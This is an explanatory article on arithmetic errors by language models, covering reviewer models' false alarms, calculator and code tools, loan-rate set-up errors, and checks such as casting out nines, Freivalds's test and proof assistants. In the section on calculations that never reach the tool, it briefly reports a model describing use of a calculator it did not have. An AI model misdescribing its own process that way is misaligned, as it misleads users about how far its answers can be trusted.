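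| Model | Planted errors detected | Correct sets flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged every set they saw, so their perfect detection rate is no evidence that they can tell sets with errors from sets without them.

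Claude Sonnet 4's result is also less impressive than it looks. Some planted errors could be spotted by their decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted numbers, the model detected 79.0 percent of the errors, still without a false alarm. With only 43 correct sets, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.2 percent.

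Bad arithmetic caused few of the false alarms. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 sets, and in 39 of them it had found a real difference with a harmless cause. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, compared that with total current assets of $35.0 billion, and reported an error. The statements showed only selected lines, and the missing $16.8 billion was in current assets that they didn't list. The model had in effect made a set-up error by comparing two amounts that had no reason to be equal, and a calculator would only have confirmed the difference.

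The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms, because its checklist included simplified subtotals that hold only when every line is visible. Panda has written a version that warns about missing lines but hasn't yet compared the models on it. A program with fixed accounting rules found only 51.6 percent of the planted errors. It raised no false alarms, because it tested only relationships known to hold in the correct sets.

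Results also varied between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 correct sets, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. A business that upgrades its reviewer model should test it again on both correct and faulty documents.

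## What does a calculator or code fix, and what errors remain?

A developer can have ordinary software check a sum instead of asking a second model. Calculators and programming languages don't make carry or misalignment errors, and they give the same answer every time. A model with access to these tools can still fail to call them, give them the wrong problem, ignore the result or copy it incorrectly.

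### How a tool call works

For the shopper's bill, a tool call would go through these steps:

1. Before the conversation starts, the developer adds a description of the calculator to the model's input. It gives the tool's name, its purpose and the format of a request.
2. The model writes a request in this format, such as (24 + 38 + 65) * 0.83 * 1.08 between two agreed markers.
3. The surrounding software recognises the closing marker, pauses the model and passes the expression to a separate program, often on another machine.
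4. The program returns 113.8428, and the software adds this number to the text, labelled as a result.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It can write its reply or make another request.

The model receives the result of a calculator or code as tokens, like the rest of the text. It can use the result in later forward passes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A calculator of this kind evaluates one expression at a time. With a Python interpreter, the model can write a whole program that stores values, repeats steps or searches through thousands of cases. In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced an influential version of this called program-aided language models, or PAL. Their model wrote its solution to a word problem as a Python program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer.

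### How much tools help

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured what a calculator adds on three tasks:

- 1,319 word problems from GSM-Hard, a set that Gao's team made by replacing the small numbers in school problems with large ones. One asks how much fibre a robe needs if it takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue and half as much white.
- 1,000 products of several numbers, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.
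- 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits.

The models could write up to 512 tokens per reply, so they had room to work through a problem rather than answer directly. The table gives the accuracy of five of the seven models, first without the calculator and then when the researchers made them use it.

| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% → 75% | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% |
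| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% → 64% | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% → 57% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% → 55% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% → 2% | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Apart from Llama, these models made almost no mistakes in plain multiplication once they had a calculator. Without one, even GPT-5.5 got about one in five squares wrong. On the word problems, where the model has to work out what to calculate, only GPT-5.5 improved.

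A small change in accuracy can hide larger changes in both directions. With the calculator, Gemma corrected its answers to about 8 percent of the word problems, but it got another 12 percent or so wrong that it had solved without help. The short reply limit may have contributed to such losses, and models with more room to reason might do better.

Tools can also make up for a model's small size. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, where the tools included code execution and software for solving logic puzzles, GPT-5-nano nearly matched GPT-5 with tools but fell far behind it without them. GPT-5 with tools got 97.3 percent of the basic arithmetic and statistics tasks right, but only 71.7 percent of the hardest group, which included Sudoku and other puzzles with many constraints.

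The number puzzle Countdown separates arithmetic from planning. Players combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 5 and 24 can reach 44 with 24 + 4 × 5. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model on worked examples and tested it on 1,024 new puzzles. It solved 26.4 percent on the first attempt, while a version trained on examples with calculator calls solved 35.8 percent. The calculator may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also corrected arithmetic mistakes in those examples and generated new reasoning to follow the corrections.

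Xu and Wang then trained both versions further, rewarding correct final answers. With the same training method, accuracy was 50.6 percent without the calculator and 56.6 percent with it. The best method raised the calculator version to 66.0 percent, so it still failed on about a third of the puzzles. Before adding the calculator, they had found that planning errors became much more common when a puzzle had four numbers instead of three. A calculator can compute that (24 − 5) × 4 is 76, but the model still has to find the combination that makes 44.

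### Calculations that never reach the tool

When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added long numbers with a short Python script, and its accuracy no longer fell sharply as the numbers grew. It still made some errors, and in some of those cases it hadn't run any code. A model's reply doesn't reliably show whether it used a tool. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described using a calculator it didn't have.

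Wu and colleagues also let the models choose when to call the calculator. GPT-5.5 called it for 29 percent of the word problems, 66 percent of the products and all the squares. This was fairly sensible, because it needed the least help with the products it did without the calculator. It scored 73 percent on the word problems this way and 75 percent when it had to use the calculator every time, a difference that could be due to chance.

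Other models were worse at choosing when to use the calculator. Mistral Small 3.1 got only 31 percent of the products right by itself but called the calculator for 11 percent of them. Gemma called it for 94 percent of the word problems, including most of those where the calculator didn't help. Asking a model whether it needs help isn't reliable either. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help with the word problems, but it sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it didn't need help.

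The researchers tried to improve these choices with a probe that predicts whether a model will fail without the tool. On the word problems, the probe reduced Gemma's call rate from 94 to 29 percent and raised its accuracy from 56 to 59 percent. But Gemma also scored 59 percent when it never used the calculator, so the benefit came from avoiding harmful calls.

On the products, the probe lowered accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B scored 100 percent when it decided for itself whether to use the calculator but 91 percent when the probe decided, and Gemma fell from 100 to 88 percent. Predicting which calculations a model will get wrong makes sense when calls are expensive, as with a paid web search. A calculator costs almost nothing to run, so for plain arithmetic it is safer to use it every time, and a developer can require this.

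### Setting up the wrong calculation

Choosing perfectly when to use the calculator would not have solved all the word problems. Wu and colleagues calculated the score each model would have had if it had always made the better choice in hindsight. For GPT-5.5, that score was 76 percent, so it got about 24 percent of the problems wrong both with the calculator and without it. They don't break these failures down by cause.

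A loan shows how a set-up error can survive exact arithmetic. Suppose someone asks for the monthly payment on a $240,000 loan over 30 years at 6 percent. If P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of equal payments, due at the end of each month, the payment is

M = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

Here P is 240,000 and n is 360, but the question leaves r open:

- If 6 percent is a nominal annual rate, compounded monthly, then r = 0.06/12, or 0.5 percent. The payment is $1,438.92.
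- If 6 percent is an effective annual rate, the interest over a year, including interest on earlier interest, comes to exactly 6 percent. Then r = 1.06^(1/12) − 1, or about 0.4868 percent, and the payment is $1,414.49.

The difference of $24.43 a month adds up to nearly $8,800 over 30 years. Other details of the contract also affect the payment. At the nominal rate, for example, it would be $1,431.76 if due at the start of each month.

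The arithmetic doesn't show which of these the borrower will have to pay, and repeating it gives the same number. A program could simulate all 360 payments and confirm that the balance ends at zero, apart from rounding, but either rate would pass this test as long as the program used the same r as the formula. The answer depends on what the lender means by 6 percent, and a model that picks one meaning without saying so may answer a different question from the one the user asked. American lenders normally quote mortgage rates as nominal rates, so $1,438.92 is the better guess for an American loan, but the borrower should check the contract.

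### Code in place of reasoning

Access to code can also change how a model approaches a problem. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They used GPT-5 to select problems that code can help with but not fully solve.

The researchers judged the reasoning in three ways, using only problems that the model had answered correctly. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code and picked the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A separate model, trained to grade mathematical steps, also scored the solutions. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

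| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Steps of the reference solution missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Score from the step grader | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With code, the models got more answers right but justified them less well. The accuracy gains varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 45.1 to 64.4 percent and Claude Opus 4 from 28.0 to 40.5 percent, while the other five models gained only 1.3 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1-mini became slightly less accurate.

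GPT-5 also recorded whether each solution contained errors of logic, unsupported assumptions, a wrong strategy, or mistakes in algebra and arithmetic. With code, mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became less common. The other three kinds of error became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

One of Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions shows what can go wrong. The task was to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. For example, the numbers 6 to 11 work because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model began with algebra, then wrote a script that tried many starting numbers. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

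The three sets are correct, but a search that stops somewhere can't rule out a larger solution. A short argument can. If the smallest number is n, the product of one pair is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), while the products of the other two pairs add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The second expression minus the first is

n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3),

which is positive for every n greater than 6. No larger set can work, so a search only needs to cover the first six starting numbers.

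Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this habit of replacing reasoning with computation "Tool-Induced Myopia". They manually checked 70 solutions that their measures had marked as especially suspicious and found it in 54.3 percent. Because they had selected the worst cases, this figure doesn't show how common the habit is overall.

The evidence that code causes worse reasoning is also less clear than the averages suggest. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from code, GPT-5 preferred the solutions that used it. The models also solved more problems with code, and if the additional problems were harder, their solutions may have had more gaps for that reason alone. Solutions with more tool calls tended to have worse reasoning, but harder problems may need more calls.

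If the answer is right, a gap in the justification does no harm to someone who only needs the number. The gap matters when the user relies on the explanation, or when the same shortcut fails on another problem. But discouraging the shortcut can reduce accuracy. When GPT-4.1 was told to treat the results of code "only as helpful hints", GPT-5 rated the new solutions above the old ones in 52.7 percent of comparisons, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions improved the model's reasoning and raised accuracy slightly above the original level, to 27.6 percent.

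### Results ignored or copied wrongly

Even after a correct calculation, the model may not use the result. In a problem described by Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, a model had to find the point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9 closest to the origin and give the square of its distance. The code returned 17, which is correct. The model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave that as its answer. (The squared distance is 18 where the curve crosses the horizontal axis, but other points are closer.)

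The researchers used a language model to search more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use code for conflicts between the model's reasoning and the tool's output. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of these conflicts, the model kept its own result. The researchers also examined four models on four sets of problems. In every combination, at least 15 percent of the errors occurred because the model had ignored a correct result.

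Always accepting the tool's output would still leave errors, because the code can be wrong. If a model's program uses the wrong interest rate but its text gives the right payment, the model should keep the payment in the text. A conflict between the two shows that there is an error, but not whether it is in the code or the text.

Xu and colleagues propose using the model's confidence in its code to choose. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the likeliest token at each of the n positions in the code, the confidence score is

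C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

This is a geometric mean, so a few very uncertain tokens lower it noticeably. If C is above a chosen threshold, the software adds an instruction to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, it adds an instruction to use the result to reconsider the reasoning and the code.

This method raised the average accuracy of each of eight models across five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7 to 69.2 percent. The models had only 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. The method also can't detect errors the model makes confidently. For example, a model that has often seen the standard loan formula could write it with high confidence even if the lender uses an effective rate.

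In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B did worse with a calculator than without one. With the calculator, it solved 10 word problems that it had previously got wrong, but failed on 219 that it had got right. On the multiplication problems, it lost 166 correct answers and gained none. The researchers attribute this to the model failing to use the calculator or its output properly. When using the calculator was optional, the model still called it for 97 percent of the word problems and all the multiplication problems, so a developer who checked only whether it made the calls would miss the failure.

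Finally, a model can accept a result and still write it down incorrectly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did in its long additions. Copying is easier than adding, because each digit is already in the text and there are no carries to work out. But the model still has to produce every token of the number, so the chance of an error grows with the number's length. If it had an independent 99.99 percent chance of copying each digit correctly, it would still get about 1 percent of 100-digit numbers wrong. For a short amount such as $113.84, the risk would be much smaller.

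### Rounding and floating-point numbers

Ordinary software also has limits, but they are predictable. Most programming languages store fractions as binary floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits. Many simple decimals have no exact binary form, so Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004.

These errors are usually too small to matter, but they can affect rounding. Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67 instead of 2.68, because the number it stores is slightly less than 2.675. Programs that handle money often avoid this by counting in whole cents or using a decimal number type.

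Very large whole numbers are a problem only if the program treats them as floating-point numbers. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to square 4,834,314,033,913, which gives a 26-digit number. Python's integers can store all 26 digits exactly. In the usual floating-point format, neighbouring values of this size are about 4.3 billion apart, so the last digits would almost certainly be wrong. A model can cause this error just by writing a decimal point after the number in its code.

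The correct answer can also depend on the rounding rules. The exact loan payment in the nominal case is slightly more than $1,438.92. If the borrower pays the rounded amount every month, the small shortfalls and the interest on them add a little over a dollar to the last payment. A lender has to specify when to round and what to do with the remainder, and a program written by a model has to follow the same rules.

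## Which external checks catch which numerical errors?

A model can ignore a correct tool result or copy it wrongly, so the number in its reply still needs an external check. A good check is also independent, meaning that the cause of the original error doesn't make the check fail too.

Computer scientists have faced the same problem with ordinary programs. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, by Mori and Itoh, describes Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's idea of a program checker, which runs the program under test and reports, with a high probability of being right, whether that program is correct. A checker that repeats the calculation could repeat the mistake. One way to prevent this, mentioned in *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel*, is to allow the checker less time than the fastest known program for the task, which forces it to use a different method. Some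 of the oldest arithmetic checks, which people can do in their heads, meet this condition.

### Checking 127 × 82

Sato found that GPT-5.2 gave 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. This error is a good test case because two common checks miss it.

The most thorough check is to recompute the product with ordinary software and compare the result with the model's answer. This takes very little effort and exposes every calculation error. But it requires the original numbers and the formula, and if the formula is wrong, recomputing gives the same wrong result.

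Another check is to reverse the calculation. Dividing 10314 by 82 gives about 125.78 instead of 127, so 10314 is the wrong product for 82 × 127. The Math Doctors, a website that answers mathematics questions, suggests checking subtraction by adding and division by multiplying. This method is most useful when the reverse operation is easier, as with square roots. It needs some tolerance for rounding, since squaring 1.4142, the rounded square root of 2, gives 1.99996. It also can't show which of two square roots a question called for, since 8 and −8 both square to 64.

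A size estimate takes a few seconds and no equipment. Rounding the factors gives 130 × 80 = 10,400, and 10314 is within 1 percent of that. For a stricter check, a reader can round both factors down and then both up. This shows that the product must lie between 120 × 80 = 9,600 and 130 × 90 = 11,700, and 10314 is within that range.

The last digit is just as quick to check, because it depends only on the last digits of the factors. Here 7 × 2 = 14, which ends in 4, as does 10314. The last two digits of 10314 are both correct.

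A remainder check compares the remainders from dividing each number by a small number such as 9 or 11. The table shows the result of each check for 10314.

| Check | Expected for 127 × 82 | Found for 10314 | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size estimate | about 10,400 | 10,314 | no |
| Last digit | 4 | 4 | no |
| Last two digits | 14 | 14 | no |
| Remainder by 9 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Remainder by 11 | 8 | 7 | yes |
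| Division by 82 | 127 | about 125.78 | yes |
| Recomputation | 10414 | 10314 | yes |

Checking an answer's rough size and last digit may fail here because those checks largely repeat what the model has already done. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, and GPT-5.2 may multiply in much the same way.

The remainders that models often represent internally, such as those after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, depend only on a number's last two digits. Remainders after division by 9 and 11 depend on every digit, so they are probably more independent of what the model has already got right. However, the last digit isn't always reliable. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a probe of a small Llama model further trained on arithmetic could read the last digits of the two numbers being added, but hardly ever the last digit of their sum.

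### Casting out nines and elevens

A whole number leaves the same remainder after division by 9 as the sum of its digits, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9. A 4 in the hundreds column therefore contributes the same remainder as a 4 in the units column. The digits of 127 and 82 each add up to 10, so both numbers leave 1, and their product should leave 1 × 1 = 1. The digits of 10314 add up to 9, which leaves 0, so that answer must be wrong.

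This is called casting out nines. According to MathWorld's *Casting Out Nines*, the method probably comes from the Indian subcontinent and reached Europe through the Arabs. It works for addition, subtraction and multiplication. If dividing a by b gives quotient q and remainder r, the check uses a = qb + r. For example, 1000 ÷ 37 is 27 with remainder 1. When divided by 9, 27 leaves 0 and 37 leaves 1, so the right side leaves 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which matches the remainder when 1000 is divided by 9.

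Powers of ten are alternately one more and one less than a multiple of 11, so the reader can find a number's remainder by alternately adding and subtracting its digits, starting from the units. For 127, this gives 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. For 82, it gives 2 − 8 = −6, or 5 after adding 11. The product should therefore leave a remainder of 6 × 5 = 30, or 8 after subtracting 22, but 10314 gives 4 − 1 + 3 − 0 + 1 = 7.

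Both checks take much less work than multiplying. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, while casting out nines takes about 80 single-digit additions.

Engineers have built the same idea into computers. In *Digital Fault Diagnosis by Low-Cost Arithmetical Coding Techniques*, Avizienis (1970) describes a design in which the main processor calculates the result and a separate processor works only with the remainders. If the two disagree, one of them has made an error, but the check can't show which. Avizienis recommends divisors such as 3, 7 and 15, which are one less than a power of two. A circuit can find these remainders by adding short groups of binary digits, just as a person adds decimal digits to find the remainder for 9. Sullivan (2010) says in *Application of residue codes for error detection in modern computers* that these checks, called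 residue codes, have been in use for decades.

Remainder checks need exact whole numbers. The shopper's total before rounding was $113.8428, and without the decimal points, the calculation is 127 × 83 × 108 = 1,138,428. Both sides leave 0 after division by 9. But the rounded total in cents, 11,384, leaves 8, so the check would reject it even though it is correct. Casting out nines would also miss 127 miscopied as 128, because 108 is a multiple of 9 and makes the remainder 0 whatever the other factors are.

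### Matching the checks to the errors

Let E be the stated result minus the true one. As Avizienis explains, a remainder check misses an error exactly when E is a multiple of the divisor. Checking remainders by 9 therefore misses one random error in nine, and checking by 11 misses one in eleven. Checking both the remainder by 9 and the last digit misses about one random error in 90, as MathPages notes, and checking remainders by both 9 and 11 misses one in 99. Models' errors aren't random, so these checks miss some kinds of error much more often than this and always catch others.

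A lone wrong carry makes the result too high or too low by a power of ten, so

E = ±10ᵏ.

The nines and elevens checks always catch an error that is a power of ten, because no power of ten is a multiple of 9 or 11. They would catch the error in GPT-5.2's product, which was off by 10², whatever the cause. Checking the last digit never catches a carrying error, because nothing carries into the units column. In long multiplication, a carry can be wrong by more than 1, as may have happened when a Qwen model gave 34 × 29 as 1006 instead of 986. That error is 2 × 10, which the nines check also catches. It catches any carry that is wrong by 1 to 8, because the resulting error is never a multiple of 9.

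There is one exception, which occurs when a model writes the answer from left to right. In 1,442 + 2,552 = 3,994, the tens add up to 9, so nothing should carry into the hundreds. A model that has already written the 3 and then carries a 1 by mistake gets 9 + 1 = 10 in the hundreds and may write 0. The answer, 3,094, is 900 too low. Because 900 is a multiple of 9 but not of 11, casting out nines misses the error and casting out elevens catches it.

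Two wrong carries can also cancel in both checks. If one makes the result too high by 10,000 and the other makes it too low by 100, E is 9,900, which is a multiple of both 9 and 11. The nines check always misses two wrong carries in opposite directions, and the elevens check misses them too if they are an even number of columns apart. The nines check always catches two in the same direction. For example, the wrong answer from Qwen3-4B that Wen and colleagues printed was too high by 100,000 + 1,000. The nines check catches this because the remainders of the three numbers add up to 6, but the answer leaves 8.

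Two wrong carries in the same sum are fairly rare if carry errors are as independent as Bie and colleagues found for some models. Suppose a sum has 15 close carries and the model gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time, equally often in either direction. About 14 percent of such sums will be wrong, most of them with a single wrong carry. Fewer than 1 percent of all sums will have two. Casting out nines would then catch about 97 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 89 percent if the errors were random.

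Misalignment errors behave very differently. If a model adds A and B as if A had moved s places to the left, then

E = (A × 10ˢ + B) − (A + B) = A × (10ˢ − 1).

Casting out nines never catches an exact shift, because the factor 10ˢ − 1 (9, 99, 999 and so on) is always a multiple of 9. The factor is a multiple of 11 only when s is even, so casting out elevens catches a shift by an odd number of places unless A itself is a multiple of 11. The most common shifts that Bie and colleagues found were of one and three places, both odd.

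For example, 147,501 + 255,499 = 403,000. Shifting the first number one place to the left changes the sum to 1,730,509. The remainder by 9 is still 7, but the remainder by 11 changes from 4 to 0, so only the check by 11 catches the error. An earlier example, 555,555 + 123,456, is an exception because 555,555 is a multiple of 11. Its shifted sum, 5,679,006, passes both checks.

A rough estimate of the sum catches the error in either case. When the two numbers have the same length, shifting one of them makes the sum at least 1.8 times too large. An estimate can miss the shift only if the shifted number is much smaller than the other. The last digit also reveals an exact shift, unless the shifted number ends in 0. In the example, the last digits are 5 and 6, so the sum should end in 1, but 5,679,006 ends in 6.

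Models that misalign digits often make further mistakes in the later digits, so casting out nines may still show that the answer is wrong.

People often swap neighbouring digits when they copy a number. If the digits are a and b, the error is

E = ±9 × (a − b) × 10ᵏ,

so it always escapes nines, as The Math Doctors' *Casting Out Nines* warns. Elevens always catch it, because a − b is at most 9 in size and can't supply a factor of 11. The reporting error in the shopper's bill, $113.48 instead of $113.84, was a swap of this kind. But software that still has the calculator's output doesn't need remainders to find it. It can compare the two numbers directly, after rounding.

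Casting out nines also misses an extra zero, because a zero doesn't change the sum of the digits. MathWorld reproduces a page from 1824 on which a teenage Abraham Lincoln multiplied 3,456,782 by 30,406. The product is 105,106,913,492, but he wrote 1,005,106,913,492. He then cast out nines, got 5 on both sides and didn't find the mistake. An estimate of 3.5 million × 30,000, or 105 billion, would have shown that his answer was almost ten times too large. Casting out elevens would also have caught the error, because his answer leaves a remainder of 0 and the correct product leaves 9.

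The table shows when each quick check exposes an error.

| Error | Size estimate | Last digit | Remainder by 9 | Remainder by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone wrong carry (off by a power of ten) | only near the front | never | always | always |
| Two wrong carries in opposite directions | only near the front | never | never | if an odd number of columns apart |
| Number shifted by 1 or 3 places | usually | unless it ends in 0 | never | unless 11 divides it |
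| Number shifted by 2 places | usually | unless it ends in 0 | never | never |
| Neighbouring digits swapped | only near the front | only if the last digit moves | never | always |
| Extra zero inside the answer | always | never | never | unless 11 divides the part before it |
| Random wrong answer | only if far off | 9 times in 10 | 8 times in 9 | 10 times in 11 |
| Wrong formula, calculated correctly | only if far off | never | never | never |

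Recomputing the result with software catches every error in the table except the last, so it is the better choice for an ordinary sum when software is available. The quick checks are useful when a reader has only a pencil or when recomputing would take too long.

### Totals that must agree

In accounts and reports, you can often calculate the same amount in two ways. The row totals of a table must add up to the same amount as the column totals, and the closing balance must equal the opening balance plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out. These checks require only addition and subtraction. They can expose wrong entries, missing lines and sometimes a wrong formula, but they can miss errors that cancel each other.

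Suppose a bakery spends $5 on materials and $1 on labour for each batch of bread, and $2 on materials and $6 on labour for each batch of cakes. One branch makes 2 batches of bread and 3 of cakes, and the other makes 1 of bread and 4 of cakes. A model might fill in the cost table incorrectly, as shown.

| Branch | Materials, correct | Labour, correct | Materials, stated | Labour, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
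| First | $16 | $20 | $17 | $19 |
| Second | $13 | $25 | $12 | $26 |
| Total | $29 | $45 | $29 | $45 |

All four stated costs are wrong, but every total is right. The two branches still total $36 and $38, and the columns still add up to $29 and $45. Larger tables allow more errors of this kind, which leave the totals unchanged. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that the number of totals grows in proportion to a table's width, while the number of entries grows with its square. A table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries but only 200 row and column totals.

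A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the cost table is the product of two matrices. Matrix A holds the batches per branch, matrix B holds the costs per batch, and their product, C, holds the costs per branch. Each entry of C is a sum of products, such as 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16. Large matrix products are common in statistics, engineering and forecasting, and they are slow to calculate.

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check them that uses chance to prevent errors from cancelling. It checks the total of a random selection of columns instead of all of them:

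1. Toss a coin for each column of C to decide whether to include it.
2. Add up the included columns of B. In the bakery, if only materials are included, this gives $5 for bread and $2 for cakes.
3. Multiply A by this single column. The branches should have spent 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = $16 and 1 × 5 + 4 × 2 = $13.
4. Add up the same columns of C and compare. The stated table has $17 and $12, so it is wrong.

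The check would have missed the error if it had included both columns or neither. With both included, it would have compared the row totals. Two of the four possible outcomes of the coin tosses expose the error.

A wrong table never has a better than even chance of passing. If the table is wrong, at least one entry is off by some amount d. Leave the coin tosses for all the other columns as they are, and consider only the toss for this entry's column. Including the column changes the difference in that row by d, so the difference can't be zero both with and without it. At least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. After k independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most

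(1/2)ᵏ.

With 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong matrix product passes the test is less than one in a million. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, which takes about 3 million, so 20 rounds take about 60 million. The coin tosses must come after the answer, or a program could produce a wrong matrix that passes the test for those tosses. With decimal numbers, the comparison also needs a small tolerance for rounding.

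Such a large saving requires accepting a small risk of error. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, proved that a test that is right for every input takes essentially as long as multiplying the matrices, at least when both use exact numbers, meaning that the number of steps grows at the same rate for both as the matrices get larger.

### When the formula is wrong

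If a model wrongly takes 9 percent off the shopper's $127, the total is $115.57. Checking the multiplication won't catch the mistake, because 127 × 0.91 is exactly 115.57. The last digit is right, since 7 × 1 = 7, and casting out nines gives 1 on both sides. A calculator gives the same total, and dividing it by 0.91 returns 127.

None of these checks could have found the mistake, because they compare the stated number with the value of the formula, and here the two are equal. The same is true of Freivalds's test if someone supplies the wrong matrices. To find a set-up error, a check has to use information from outside the formula, such as the units, the other lines of a bill or a case with a known answer.

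Checking the units is the easiest of these checks. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for an 18-kilogram child, and the syrup contains 10 milligrams per millilitre. The child needs 5 × 18 = 90 milligrams, and dividing by 10 gives 9 millilitres. If a model multiplies by 10 instead, it gets 900 milligrams squared per millilitre, which isn't a volume. If the weight is in pounds and the model carries the units through the calculation, the result contains "pounds per kilogram", which shows that a conversion is missing.

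The check fails if someone has labelled pounds as kilograms. It also misses the shopper's error, because percentages have no units, and it can't distinguish a nominal interest rate from an effective one.

A detailed bill is more useful to the shopper. If the prices add up to $127.00, the discount is $21.59 and the tax is $8.43, the total should be $113.84, so a total of $115.57 doesn't match the lines. This check works only if the lines don't come from the same wrong formula as the total. If the model replaces the discount and tax with a single line called "net discount, 9 percent", the bill adds up to $115.57 and the check misses the error. Totals can also fail to match when there is no error, as they did in Panda's tests when the accounts left out some lines.

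Known limits test a formula in cases where the answer is obvious. For a loan of P with a monthly interest rate r and n monthly payments, three such cases are:

- with no interest, each payment must be P/n;
- with a single payment, it must be P(1 + r), the loan plus one month's interest;
- as the number of payments grows without limit, the payment must approach Pr, which covers the interest alone.

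A formula that fails any of these is wrong, but one that passes all three may be wrong too. A model might add up the interest as if the borrower owed the full amount for the whole term, and then divide by the number of payments:

M = P(1 + rn)/n.

This gives the right answer in all three cases. But for $240,000 over 360 months at 0.5 percent a month, it gives $1,866.67, almost $428 more than the correct $1,438.92.

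Putting the answer back into the original problem exposes this error. A program can start with $240,000 and, each month, add the interest and subtract $1,866.67. The balance reaches zero in the 207th month instead of the 360th. Substitution can't catch a wrong r, because it checks only whether the answer solves the equation, not whether the equation fits the question.

Substituting a number can also test a formula that should hold for all numbers. If a model expands (x − 3)(x + 5) as x² + 2x + 15, trying x = 1 gives −12 on one side and 18 on the other, because the last sign is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree for at most two values of x, so a whole number chosen at random from 1 to 1,000 has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of missing such an error.

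The most demanding way to test a formula is to derive the answer again by a different route. A preprint quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, describes how physicists did this with a formula for how certain particles scatter. GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured the formula, and another OpenAI model had produced a proof. The physicists checked the formula by hand with an established step-by-step method. They also confirmed that it behaved correctly in a known limit and satisfied several identities that weren't obvious from its form. A wrong formula would have been unlikely to pass all of these tests.

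Such a derivation should start from the question, not the earlier working. If the shopper calculates each item separately but still takes 9 percent off, the three amounts will add up to the same wrong total.

### Proof assistants

For a mathematical claim, the strongest check is a proof that a computer can verify step by step. Lean is the most popular tool for this among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A user writes a precise statement and a proof, and a small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Users can also export proofs and have them checked independently, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on the method used.

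Lean would accept a proof that 127 × 82 = 10414 and reject any attempt to prove that it is 10314, but a calculator is enough to catch that error. A proof assistant is more useful for claims about infinitely many cases, which recomputing cannot cover. Writing such proofs used to take experts a lot of time, but Taylor reports that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers.

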